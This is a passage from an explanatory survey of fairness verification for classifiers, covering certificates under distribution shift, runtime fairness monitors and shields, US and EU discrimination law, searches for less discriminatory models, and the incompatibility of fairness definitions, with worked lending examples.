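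A developer could also train a second model to learn the rule from people's opinions about which pairs of applicants are alike. The certificate would then depend on who gave those opinions, which pairs they saw, and the second model, which might be wrong about applicants unlike those in the survey.

### Counterexamples that describe nobody

Changing one attribute and keeping the others can produce an impossible person. The income data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only the sex of a married man creates a female husband. Akash and colleagues acknowledge this and use rules of thumb to exclude some such cases. Other counterexamples are possible but unlikely. Biswas and Rajan give the example of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race.

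A verifier that treats all inputs alike may therefore reject a network because of inputs describing people who will never apply. The share of inputs it proves fair can also mislead, since 80% of inputs may cover far more or far fewer than 80% of applicants. Ma and colleagues measured violations in both real records and randomly generated inputs. In the reoffending data, changing a person's age altered the prediction for 45% of real records but 11% of random inputs. In the bank data, the figures were 1% of real records and 7% of random inputs.

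Developers can add constraints that exclude people who could not exist, or they can limit the proof to a target group, such as salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. Akash and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce more realistic records. All these remedies require some knowledge of the population, although constraints need only specify which people can exist, not how common they are. The certificate can be worthless for anyone the constraints wrongly exclude, and people with unusual combinations of features are most likely to be left out.

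## Certificates for changed populations, and monitoring after deployment

A proof of group fairness holds for one population model, but the population a classifier is used on changes over time. A lender that starts advertising to students, for example, will receive more applications from young people with short credit histories. Researchers call a difference between the assumed population and the real one a distribution shift. To address it, some prove fairness for a range of populations before deployment, and others monitor the classifier's decisions once it is in use. Since 2024, some monitoring tools have also been able to correct decisions.

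### Certifying a range of populations

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, compute an upper limit on a classifier's error rate or another measure of loss. The limit holds for every population that lies within a set distance of the training data and has equal base rates across groups. They chose these populations because real test data can itself be unfair, for example through sampling bias. They argue that when base rates are equal, a high error rate shows that the model has learned a bias from its training data.

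They measure how far apart two populations are with the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √( 1 − Σ √(p · q) ),

where p and q are the shares of one type of person in populations P and Q, and the sum covers all types. (For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum.) The distance is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no type of person in common. At a distance of 0.1, the probability of any event can differ by at most 0.14 between the two.

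The method divides people into subpopulations by group and outcome. For a lender, these might be men who would repay, men who would default, women who would repay and women who would default. In "sensitive shifting", only the sizes of these subpopulations change. In "general shifting", the people within them can change too. For instance, the women who would repay might have lower incomes than before.

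Under sensitive shifting, the classifier's error rate within each subpopulation stays the same, so the method only has to find the worst mix of sizes. It looks for the largest value of

Σ k · r · E,

where k is a group's share of the population, r is the share of people with a given outcome, and E is the error rate in that subpopulation. The sizes have the form k · r because equal base rates make outcome independent of group. The search must also keep the distance within the limit. This is a convex problem, a kind that standard software solves quickly, and its solution is the exact worst case.

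General shifting is harder because the error rates can change too. The method bounds each subpopulation's error rate using the mean and variance of the classifier's loss there, then divides the possible values of k and r into a grid and solves a convex problem for each cell. The result is a valid upper bound, but it may be higher than necessary. In both cases the method needs only statistics about the classifier's errors, so the model's size doesn't affect the calculation.

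### When there is nothing to certify

If the training data are far from having equal base rates, there may be no suitable population within the chosen distance. Suppose men and women each make up half of a lender's applicants, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women would repay. The closest population with equal base rates has a base rate of about 40% for both:

| Subpopulation | Share now (p) | Share with equal base rates (q) | √(p · q) |
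|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2236 |
| Men who would default | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2739 |
| Women who would repay | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.1732 |
| Women who would default | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.3240 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.9947 |

The distance is √(1 − 0.9947), or about 0.073. With any smaller limit, the method has no population to examine and gives no certificate. For the census data, in which 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, the required distance would be about 0.09 if the sexes were equally represented.

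Kang and colleagues interpret the lack of a suitable population as a sign that the model's fairness is generally low. However, the calculation in the table does not involve the classifier, so the result would be the same for an excellent classifier and for one that decided at random.

### Results on six datasets

They tested the method on a small neural network trained separately on six datasets. The networks predicted income (with sex as the protected attribute), reoffending (race), patients' mortality (age), success in law school exams (race), the level of violent crime in a community (race) and credit risk (sex). For each network, they generated 30,000 random populations with equal base rates and compared the network's error rate on each with the certified limit. The limit was usually close to the worst error rate they found under sensitive shifting, but the gap was wider under general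 shifting.

For the income data, they also compared the trained network with a hypothetical model that has the network's overall error rate, 14.8%, in each of the four subpopulations. The table shows the certified limits on the error rate.

| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive shifting, trained network | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.397 |
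| Sensitive shifting, equal-error model | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| General shifting, trained network | 0.274 | 0.414 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.828 |
| General shifting, equal-error model | 0.266 | 0.407 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.824 |

Under sensitive shifting, the certificate clearly distinguishes the two models. The trained network's limit rises with distance because the worst population contains more of the people the network misclassifies. Under general shifting, the two models' limits differ by less than 0.01 at every distance. Most of each limit reflects how much any model's accuracy could suffer if the population changed, and hardly any of it reflects unequal treatment. At a distance of 0.3, the limits are already higher than the error rate of a coin toss. Extra conditions, such as a cap on how much the groups may differ in size, can lower the limits.

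### A guarantee about a hypothetical population

The certificate covers the people the lender serves now only if their base rates are equal. For example, the bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants makes the wrong decision for 20% of the people in each of the four subpopulations, so under sensitive shifting its certified error rate is 20% at every distance for which a certificate exists. In a population where half of each sex would repay, it would select 50% of the men and 50% of the women. Among its actual applicants, it selects 56% of the men and 44% of the women, which fails the 0.8 test.

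The certificate's link to the usual definitions of fairness is also indirect. Kang and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equalized odds both hold within ε if base rates are equal and the error rate is at most ε in every subpopulation. But the certificate limits the average error rate over the whole population, which can be low even if a small subpopulation has a high one. Under sensitive shifting, the four subpopulation error rates do not change, so an auditor could measure them on the original data. Kang and colleagues warn that people may misinterpret the certificate, for example as a promise of fair treatment for every individual.

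### Certifying the gap between groups

A newer method, from Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi's *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), certifies the disparity itself by calculating the largest gap in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates that could occur in any population near the observed one. It keeps the size of each subpopulation fixed and lets people's other features change, which is the reverse of sensitive shifting.

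They also object to the family of distances that includes the Hellinger distance, because it ignores how similar people are. Suppose a dataset records incomes in round hundreds and every income rises by one dollar. No type of person from the old population exists in the new one, so the Hellinger distance is 1, its maximum. Ehyaei and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features have to move to turn one population into the other, so a one-dollar rise counts as a tiny change.

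In the simplest version, each person's features can change by up to a set amount, so only people close to the classifier's cut-off can receive a different decision. Suppose 3% of the bank's male applicants were refused but could be accepted after such a change, and 4% of the female applicants were accepted but could be refused. The worst-case gap is then the current 12 percentage points plus 3 and 4, or 19.

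Another version limits the average movement instead, so some people can move far if others don't move. The program searches for the people whose changed decisions would widen the gap most for the least movement. Small groups are the most vulnerable. If a group makes up 5% of the population, reversing the decisions for 1% of the population, all from that group, changes its selection rate by 20 percentage points.

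Ehyaei and colleagues found in tests on eight datasets that ordinary fairness measurements can vary widely even without a shift. They trained a classifier once and measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people. The results varied most for applications for home equity credit. They also trained 10,000 support vector machines on samples from the same credit data. The worst-case gap calculated from each sample was typically larger than the gap in the full dataset, as an upper limit should be. They proved that this holds with high probability if the sample is large enough, and that a smaller permitted movement requires a larger sample.

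The method assumes that the recorded outcomes and protected attributes are correct. The auditor must also decide how much change in the population to allow for. Nobody can know how much next year's applicants will differ from this year's, and allowing for enough change to cover a recession may make it impossible to certify any useful classifier.

### What a monitor computes

A runtime monitor observes real decisions as they are made, so it doesn't rely on a guess about the population. VeriFair can also run this way on real applicants. Bastani and colleagues expected it to detect any unfairness eventually, so that the company could withdraw the model, but they accepted that an unfair model might be in use for some time before then.

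To check demographic parity, a monitor needs to count only the applicants and approvals in each group. After each decision, it updates these counts and reports a range for the gap between the groups' approval rates, with a confidence level. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on simulated lending and college admissions, and they took less than a millisecond per decision.

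That paper distinguishes "pointwise sound" monitors from "uniformly sound" ones. At 95% confidence, a pointwise sound monitor has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at any one moment, but it will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs long enough. A uniformly sound monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong. Anyone who plans to act on the first alarm needs the uniform guarantee, for the same reason that VeriFair needs its adaptive bound.

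The table applies VeriFair's bound to the bank, with 95% confidence and a permitted gap of 0.05. It assumes the observed selection rates stay at 56% and 44%.

| Applicants of each sex | Range for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.38 to 0.62 | none yet |
| 1,000 | −0.04 to 0.28 | none yet |
| 10,000 | 0.07 to 0.17 | unfair |

The monitor would need about 5,300 applicants of each sex to produce a result. By then the bank would have approved about 640 fewer women than if it had approved them at the men's rate. Henzinger and colleagues use newer statistical bounds, which should reduce the number of applicants needed.

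### What a monitor assumes

These guarantees depend on assumptions about how the decisions arise. Henzinger and colleagues treat the bank and its applicants as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. The monitor doesn't need to know these probabilities, but they must not change over time.

An outside monitor needs to assume more. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023), the monitor sees each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. It has to assume that the process has already settled into a stable pattern, and it needs an upper limit on the "mixing time", which is roughly how long the process takes to stop depending on where it started. An outsider may have no way to find out that limit.

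A monitor of this kind therefore uses data from real applicants, but it still relies on the population staying the same. If the bank changes its criteria after 10,000 decisions, the old decisions will dominate the average for a long time. The monitor can average only recent decisions instead, but having fewer decisions makes the range wider.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that, without assumptions about change, a monitor can calculate the average of past decisions exactly, since it has recorded them all, but cannot predict the long-run average. For example, a lender might refuse everyone in a group until some unknown date and approve everyone in it afterwards. Until that date, its record would look the same as that of a lender that always refuses the group.

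Some changes don't affect the decisions. In a recession, applicants with the same recorded features may become more likely to default. The classifier still makes the same decisions, so a monitor for demographic parity detects no change, although the true and false positive rates may have changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested monitoring for shifts of this kind, though its subject is classifiers that can decline to answer, not fairness. With 2,000 checks, the monitor detected a 2.5% shift in only 11.3% of cases.

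### Delays and false alarms

Monitoring equalized odds takes longer because the monitor has to wait for outcomes. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, replayed data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend within two years. The monitor therefore could not identify a false positive until two years after the first assessment. It then took less than a month to show that the false positive rates of Black and white defendants differed by more than 0.1.

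Baumeister and colleagues consider the first two years relatively unimportant because such tools stay in use for a long time. But the assessments in the dataset date from 2013 and 2014, so all of them would have come before the first alarm, and monitoring could have protected only later defendants.

Their monitor compares estimates with a threshold and does not calculate an error probability. To prevent false alarms at the start, it behaves as if it had already seen some decisions:

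estimated rate = (approvals + prior rate × weight) / (applicants + weight).

With a prior rate of 0.5 and a weight of 24, a group whose first three applicants are all refused has an estimated acceptance rate of 12/27, or 0.44, instead of 0. In a simulated company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, the monitor gave constant alarms from about the 85th time step. With VeriFair's bound, establishing the same violation with 95% confidence would take about 640 people of each sex.

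The drawback of the faster alarms is that they can also be triggered by a procedure designed to equalise acceptance rates. In 2,000 simulated rounds of university admissions with 100 applicants each, one choice of settings produced 1,031 such alarms. Baumeister and colleagues recommend choosing the settings by simulation, which requires some idea of how many people will apply.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) applies the same group's approach to public data. It presents a tool with live charts and a short notation for fairness conditions, and uses it on a European Union database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play store made more than 90% of its decisions about Italian and English content automatically. For German content the share often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it came close to 100%.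 Outsiders can therefore monitor a large system without the company's help if the law requires the company to publish its decisions. However, a difference in automation does not show that the decisions were worse for speakers of any language.

### Correcting decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, called a shield, that can overrule the classifier, whereas a monitor can only raise an alarm. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for changing it, and makes the final decision. It guarantees that the measured gap between the groups will be within the permitted limit after a fixed number of decisions, while keeping the expected total penalty as low as possible.

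Suppose a lender must have a gap of at most 0.2 between men's and women's approval rates after 20 applicants. After 19, it has approved 7 of 10 men and 4 of 9 women. If the last applicant is a woman, the shield has to approve her, because the gap will be 0.2 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the last applicant is a man, the shield has to refuse him, because approving him would leave a gap of 0.28. The classifier's output doesn't affect the decision in either case.

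To avoid disruptive corrections near the end, the shield works backwards. It starts from the acceptable final totals and calculates the least disruptive way to reach one of them from every earlier stage. The calculation stays manageable because it uses only each group's totals, not the full sequence of decisions. If the forecast of future applicants is wrong, the corrections may be more disruptive than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

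In the experiments, the shielded classifiers met the limit in every run with a fixed end point. When they had to meet it at regular intervals, they did so in most runs and failed when too few people from one group appeared. They usually lost little accuracy, but they lost more as the limit became stricter.

The guarantee applies to the record of decisions and does not make the underlying classifier fairer. It also conflicts with individual fairness, because two identical applicants can receive different decisions depending on who applied before them.

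*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a more gradual method, a shield that overrules decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record of past decisions becomes more unequal. The paper's main example is a website that should show advertisements from two companies equally often. If company A's share so far is μ, the shield might reverse the next choice of A with probability 3(μ − 0.5)² whenever μ is above 0.5. That is 3% at a share of 0.6 and 27% at 0.8. If the website would otherwise choose A 70% of the time, A's share would settle at about 0.65, so keeping it closer to 0.5 requires a function that rises more steeply. The paper gives a procedure for finding the least intrusive function that meets a given target.

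With a suitable function, the share stays within a tolerated range with high probability after an initial period, and in the long run it settles within a narrower target range. The main proofs assume that the website's own probability of choosing A is known and constant. If the website's owner retrains the program that makes the choice, the shield can still work, but with weaker guarantees.

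## The view that discrimination cannot be settled by a statistical proof

A lender can lose a discrimination case even if its classifier has a fairness certificate, and can win one despite a large gap between men's and women's approval rates. Some legal scholars and social scientists therefore argue that a proof about selection rates cannot establish whether discrimination has occurred. They point to how courts decide such cases and how much of a decision is made outside the classifier.

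### Treatment and impact in US law

US law distinguishes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

A disparate treatment case turns on the reason for a decision. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. When there is no direct evidence of an employer's motive, courts usually follow the steps that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* in 1973:

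1. Do the facts suggest discrimination? For example, the employer may have turned down a qualified applicant and kept looking for others.
2. Can the employer give a lawful reason for the decision?
3. Is that reason a pretext?

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company's education and testing requirements for its better jobs screened out a disproportionate number of Black workers. The Court held that such requirements are illegal unless business necessity justifies them, whatever the employer intended. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how a case now proceeds:

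1. Can the plaintiff show that the practice has a disparate impact on a protected group?
2. Can the defendant show a legitimate business justification for it?
3. If so, can the plaintiff show an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less impact?

A statistical gap is therefore only the start of an inquiry into discrimination. Selbst and colleagues consider it a mistake to equate disparate impact with the 0.8 threshold, which is a rule of thumb for the first step of that inquiry.

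A verifier can decide only a small part of a discrimination case, as FairSquare's original hiring rule shows. The proof that the rule selects minority applicants at about half the majority's rate would help a plaintiff establish a disparity, which is the first question in such a case. The employer would then have to show that the rule is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", in the words of the employment statute. FairSquare cannot test that, because its population model leaves out job performance. Even if the model included it, a court would have to decide how closely college rank must predict performance.

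### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 makes a similar distinction, and other directives use similar wording for sex, age, religion, disability and sexual orientation. In a direct discrimination case, a court asks whether someone was treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation was or would have been, and whether the protected attribute was the ground. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and the defendant can usually rely only on exceptions listed in the legislation.

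For indirect discrimination, the questions are:

1. Does an apparently neutral rule put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage?
2. Does the rule serve a legitimate aim?
3. Is the rule an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim?

Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. Alternatives also matter, because a rule is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim.

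Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that there is no fixed statistical test even for whether a group has been disadvantaged. A court has to decide who belongs to the group, whom to compare them with, how large a disparity matters and which evidence to admit. The acceptable disparity depends on the type of harm and on whether it reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned. They call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as intentional. A developer who builds one metric and one threshold into a system makes choices that belong to judges, and may have picked the metric on which the system looks best.

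However, they also think courts need more consistent statistics. People used to notice discrimination from a remark or an obviously unfair rule, but an applicant rejected by an algorithm may never suspect it. They therefore propose a standard starting point, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

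The example of the bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants shows how much depends on the choice of that respect. Suppose the bank offers small and large loans.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Women's share of approved | Women's share of refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Large loans | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 60% | 60% |
| All loans | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 44% | 56% |

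Women are overrepresented among the refused applicants overall, but not within either type of loan. The comparison within each type may be the right one if women chose larger loans themselves, but it hides the problem if the bank's staff steered them towards those loans. A verifier could prove both sets of figures for a suitable population model, but not which set is the right measure of discrimination.

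*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and concludes that both often rest on unstated value judgements.

### Accuracy as a defence

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, raise a problem that better statistics would not solve. A classifier can learn prejudice from past decisions without anyone intending it, which makes disparate treatment hard to prove. A disparate impact claim may also fail, because an employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts success at work, and classifiers are trained to find features that predict it. If managers have long underrated women, a classifier that accurately predicts their ratings will reject more women, and the employer can cite that accuracy as justification.

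They conclude that a remedy would require re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean, because two theories of the law's purpose conflict. The anticlassification theory holds that the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by protected attributes, while the antisubordination theory holds that it should improve the position of groups that society has kept down.

Choosing a property to verify means taking a position in this dispute. The attribute-swap test fits the anticlassification theory, while demographic parity is closer to antisubordination. The altered support vector machine in the FairSquare tests had a more lenient cut-off for women, which in a real hiring system could itself be grounds for a disparate treatment claim.

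It is also difficult to decide when a feature is an unacceptable proxy for a protected attribute. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) notes that there is no obvious point at which a feature becomes too closely correlated with the attribute, or relevant enough to use despite the correlation. A person therefore has to set the limit for the correlation that a verifier measures.

### Harm outside the modelled decision

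Selbst and colleagues go further and argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of a classifier, which is only one part of such a system. They call the most basic error the "framing trap", leaving out part of the system in which people want fairness.

The main example for this view is a tool that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its developers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain score thresholds. But judges follow such recommendations inconsistently. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of both Black and white defendants. If judges overrule 30% of these recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, and never release anyone against the tool's advice, they release 42% of Black defendants and 54% of white defendants.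 The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.78, although the proof about the tool is still correct.

The guarantee can fail even if judges treat everyone alike. A judge who releases only people with very low scores in effect moves the threshold, and that alone can break a guarantee, as a higher cut-off did for FairSquare's revised hiring rule.

Harm can also occur before the classifier receives any data. Suppose an employer's advertisement reaches 400 of 1,000 qualified men but only 200 of 1,000 qualified women, and everyone who sees it applies. If the classifier selects 10% of the applicants in each group, the employer hires 40 men and 20 women. The impact ratio among applicants is 1, but a qualified man was twice as likely to be hired as a qualified woman, a disparity that a population model based on applicants cannot reveal.

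In principle, a verifier could include these steps. The decision program could reverse some recommendations at random, as one of the altered decision trees in the FairSquare experiments did, and the population model could describe everyone qualified for the job. Selbst and colleagues themselves recommend including at least one social element, such as a judge's likely response, in the system under analysis.

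But they also warn that a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, which they call the "ripple effect trap". Judges may defer to scores at first and ignore them later, and defendants may learn how to answer a questionnaire. A proof that includes judges would hold only for judges who behave as assumed. It also could not show whether the court should use a tool at all. They mention the alternative of releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default, which would leave no classifier to verify in those cases.

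### What a proof can add to a case

Defenders of formal methods can reply that human decisions are even harder to examine. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, observe that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extremely difficult to tell whether anyone has discriminated. A manager may not know, or may not admit, why one applicant seemed better than another, whereas an investigator can rerun a classifier with the applicant's name or sex changed. This is compatible with the concern that applicants rarely notice algorithmic discrimination, because applicants lack the investigator's access to the classifier.

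A counterexample from a verifier such as Fairify can be strong evidence of disparate treatment. Two records that differ only in race but receive different decisions prove that race affects the classifier's output. Under EU law, the second record shows how a person in a comparable situation would have been treated, if the court accepts the comparison. A certificate is weaker evidence against disparate treatment, because it can rule out direct use of race but not the deliberate choice of a proxy for it.

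In a disparate impact case, a proof is most useful before deployment. Once a company has used a classifier on enough people, its records show the actual selection rates. A plaintiff with those records would probably prefer them to a result about simulated applicants. The company could hardly rebut the records with a proof, since a difference between the two might mean that its population model was wrong.

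### Automating the search for alternatives

The better reply to the legal objection concerns less discriminatory alternatives, a subject that *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) says was long "a legal backwater". Plaintiffs seldom had the data to find an alternative, and defendants had little reason to look for one. But developers can often train many classifiers that are equally accurate but make different decisions, which is called model multiplicity. Black and colleagues infer from this that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists, and they argue that a company should have to make a reasonable search for one before it uses a model with a disparate impact.

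An independent monitor examined Upstart, a company that used machine learning and data on borrowers' education to assess loan applications. The monitor found a disparate impact on Black applicants, and then found several models that reduced it while performing about as well as the original.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. It measures a classifier's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ sets how heavily false positives count. With λ = 1, the bank scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A rule that predicted repayment perfectly could lend to 40 men and 40 women who would all repay, and score 0.8 with equal selection rates. The bank therefore cannot argue that equal rates are mathematically incompatible with its current performance. But its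 data may not contain the information needed to find such a rule.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turn the search into an optimisation problem:

minimise the disparity between groups, subject to
false negative rate ≤ the current model's rate, and
false positive rate ≤ the current model's rate.

The two conditions represent the lender's business needs. A solver searches all linear classifiers for the one with the lowest disparity that meets both conditions. It returns the best one it has found and a lower bound on the disparity that any such classifier could achieve. If the best one's disparity equals the bound, no linear classifier that meets the conditions can have a lower disparity on those data. If no linear classifier meets the conditions, the solver proves that.

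They ran 18 audits, combining three datasets, two types of original model and three scenarios, with a limit of one hour each. The solver proved its answer optimal in 14, and the reduction in disparity carried over to new data in 15. In one audit of credit data, the original model refused reliable borrowers with short credit histories more often than other reliable borrowers, by 13.9 percentage points. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points. (A short credit history is not a protected attribute, but lenders use it in internal audits because it affects protected groups unequally.)

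These proofs cover only one type of model and one dataset. For a random forest trained on German credit data, Gillis and colleagues concluded that no linear classifier could match it on both error rates without a small allowance. Another random forest might still be less discriminatory. One alternative model refused none of the reliable borrowers in the data used to find it, while the original model refused 36%. Because that data had 56 features and only about 200 people, at least part of the improvement probably comes from overfitting, or learning the quirks of a sample.

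Laufer and colleagues show why a court cannot avoid this problem by setting a purely numerical test. A plaintiff could propose a rule that lends to everyone who repaid in the lender's old data and to every recent applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. They therefore define a less discriminatory alternative as a model that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory, which means somebody has to judge what is reasonable. They also prove that determining whether any such alternative exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But if an alternative must reduce the disparity by some minimum amount, a company can efficiently find a model close enough to the best one.

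### When a company may stop looking

A company can always retrain its model once more, so it needs some way to show that it has searched enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a certificate for this purpose. The company trains models repeatedly with random variations, keeps those that are accurate enough, and records the smallest disparity so far. After t models, the chance that the next one will be better is at most

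p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the permitted probability of error. Like VeriFair's bound, this one stays valid if the company decides when to stop after seeing the results. Because a disparity cannot fall below zero, the expected improvement is at most p times the smallest disparity so far.

Suppose the smallest gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points and δ is 0.05. After 100 models, p is 0.074, so one more model would reduce the gap by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is 0.1 points. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual gain per model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models.

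Since companies measure disparity on limited data, the guarantee also assumes that chance error understates the disparity of the later, apparently better models at least as much as that of the earlier ones. The guarantee covers only repeated runs of the same training procedure. A company could retrain a model 1,000 times with an unnecessary feature that harms one group and receive a valid certificate without trying to remove the feature. The company also decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth compared with the cost of training, which determines when it may stop retraining.

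### Who decides what counts as an alternative

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders deal with these questions. Most of those who described a search said that their company mainly removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few companies trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others rejected any loss of performance, and one vendor recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful.

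Executives usually had the final say, and could keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some teams produced documents to justify a disparity to regulators instead of trying to reduce it. Many lenders, fearing disparate treatment claims, also kept information about race from the people who built their models. As a result, a team might learn that its model had failed a test but not why.

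These accounts support the view that a company's organisation matters as much as its mathematics. Finding a fairer model with a solver achieves nothing if an executive can reject it for a trivial loss of accuracy. But the interviews show that formal testing can become routine when someone outside the company demands it. Participants said that regular inspections by regulators, more than lawsuits, led their companies to test models and look for alternatives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute covers it.

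The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Barocas co-wrote both the 2016 critique and several of the papers on searching for alternatives, and in his 2019 slides he defends formalisation because it can make the values behind a project explicit. Wachter and colleagues want standard statistics as evidence, and Gillis and colleagues leave people to specify the measure of disparity and the lender's permitted losses. The two sides differ more on how much to fix in advance. Some of the lenders' staff wanted regulators to set a number for the acceptable loss of performance, whereas Wachter and colleagues value the freedom of European courts to judge each disparity in its context.

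## Fairness definitions that cannot all hold at once

A company that has to prove its classifier is fair must first choose which definition of fairness to prove, and that choice can determine the result. Two verifiers using the same population model can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier if they check different definitions. When base rates differ between groups, some conflict of this kind is almost unavoidable.

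### One classifier, opposite verdicts

Suppose in a lender's population model, 50% of men and 30% of women would repay a loan. The lender's classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, regardless of sex. The expected results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women are as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 400 | 240 |
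| Would default | 500 | 700 |
| Would default and get the loan | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 0.80 | 0.63 |

A verifier for equalized odds would certify this classifier even with zero tolerance. A verifier for demographic parity would reject it, because the impact ratio of 0.76 is below the usual threshold of 0.8. A verifier for predictive parity would also reject it, unless the user allowed a difference of 0.17.

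The lender cannot raise the ratio by making the classifier more accurate. If equalized odds holds, each group's selection rate is

false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

so the gap between the groups is the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A better classifier, with rates of 90% and 10%, would have an impact ratio of 0.68, and one that never made a mistake would have a ratio of 0.6. A worse classifier can pass. If the lender approved 27% of defaulters in both groups instead of 20%, the ratio would rise to 0.80.

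The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves defaulters as often as everyone else. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the second possibility with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. In each group, the bank preselects 30% of the applicants who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not, so it preselects 30% of each group overall. This satisfies both definitions, but the selection is no better than random at identifying who would repay.

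### The exact conditions

The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity follows from an equation that holds for any classifier. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate) and PPV the share of selected people who have the predicted outcome. True positives make up p(1 − FNR) of the group and false positives (1 − p)FPR. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so

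FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses this equation to show that if two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the lending example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for men and 0.43 for women. If the lender kept the true positive rate at 80% and achieved a PPV of 0.80 for women, the false positive rate for women would have to be 8.6%, compared with 20% for men.

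The equation allows an exception that Chouldechova does not mention. If a classifier never selects anyone who would default, FPR is 0 and PPV is 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates. A lender that approved half of the reliable borrowers of each sex and no one else would satisfy both definitions, although it would wrongly refuse the other half.

A theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, rules out that exception by also taking account of the people the classifier refuses. It concerns scores between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

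- calibration: among the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the predicted outcome
- people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups
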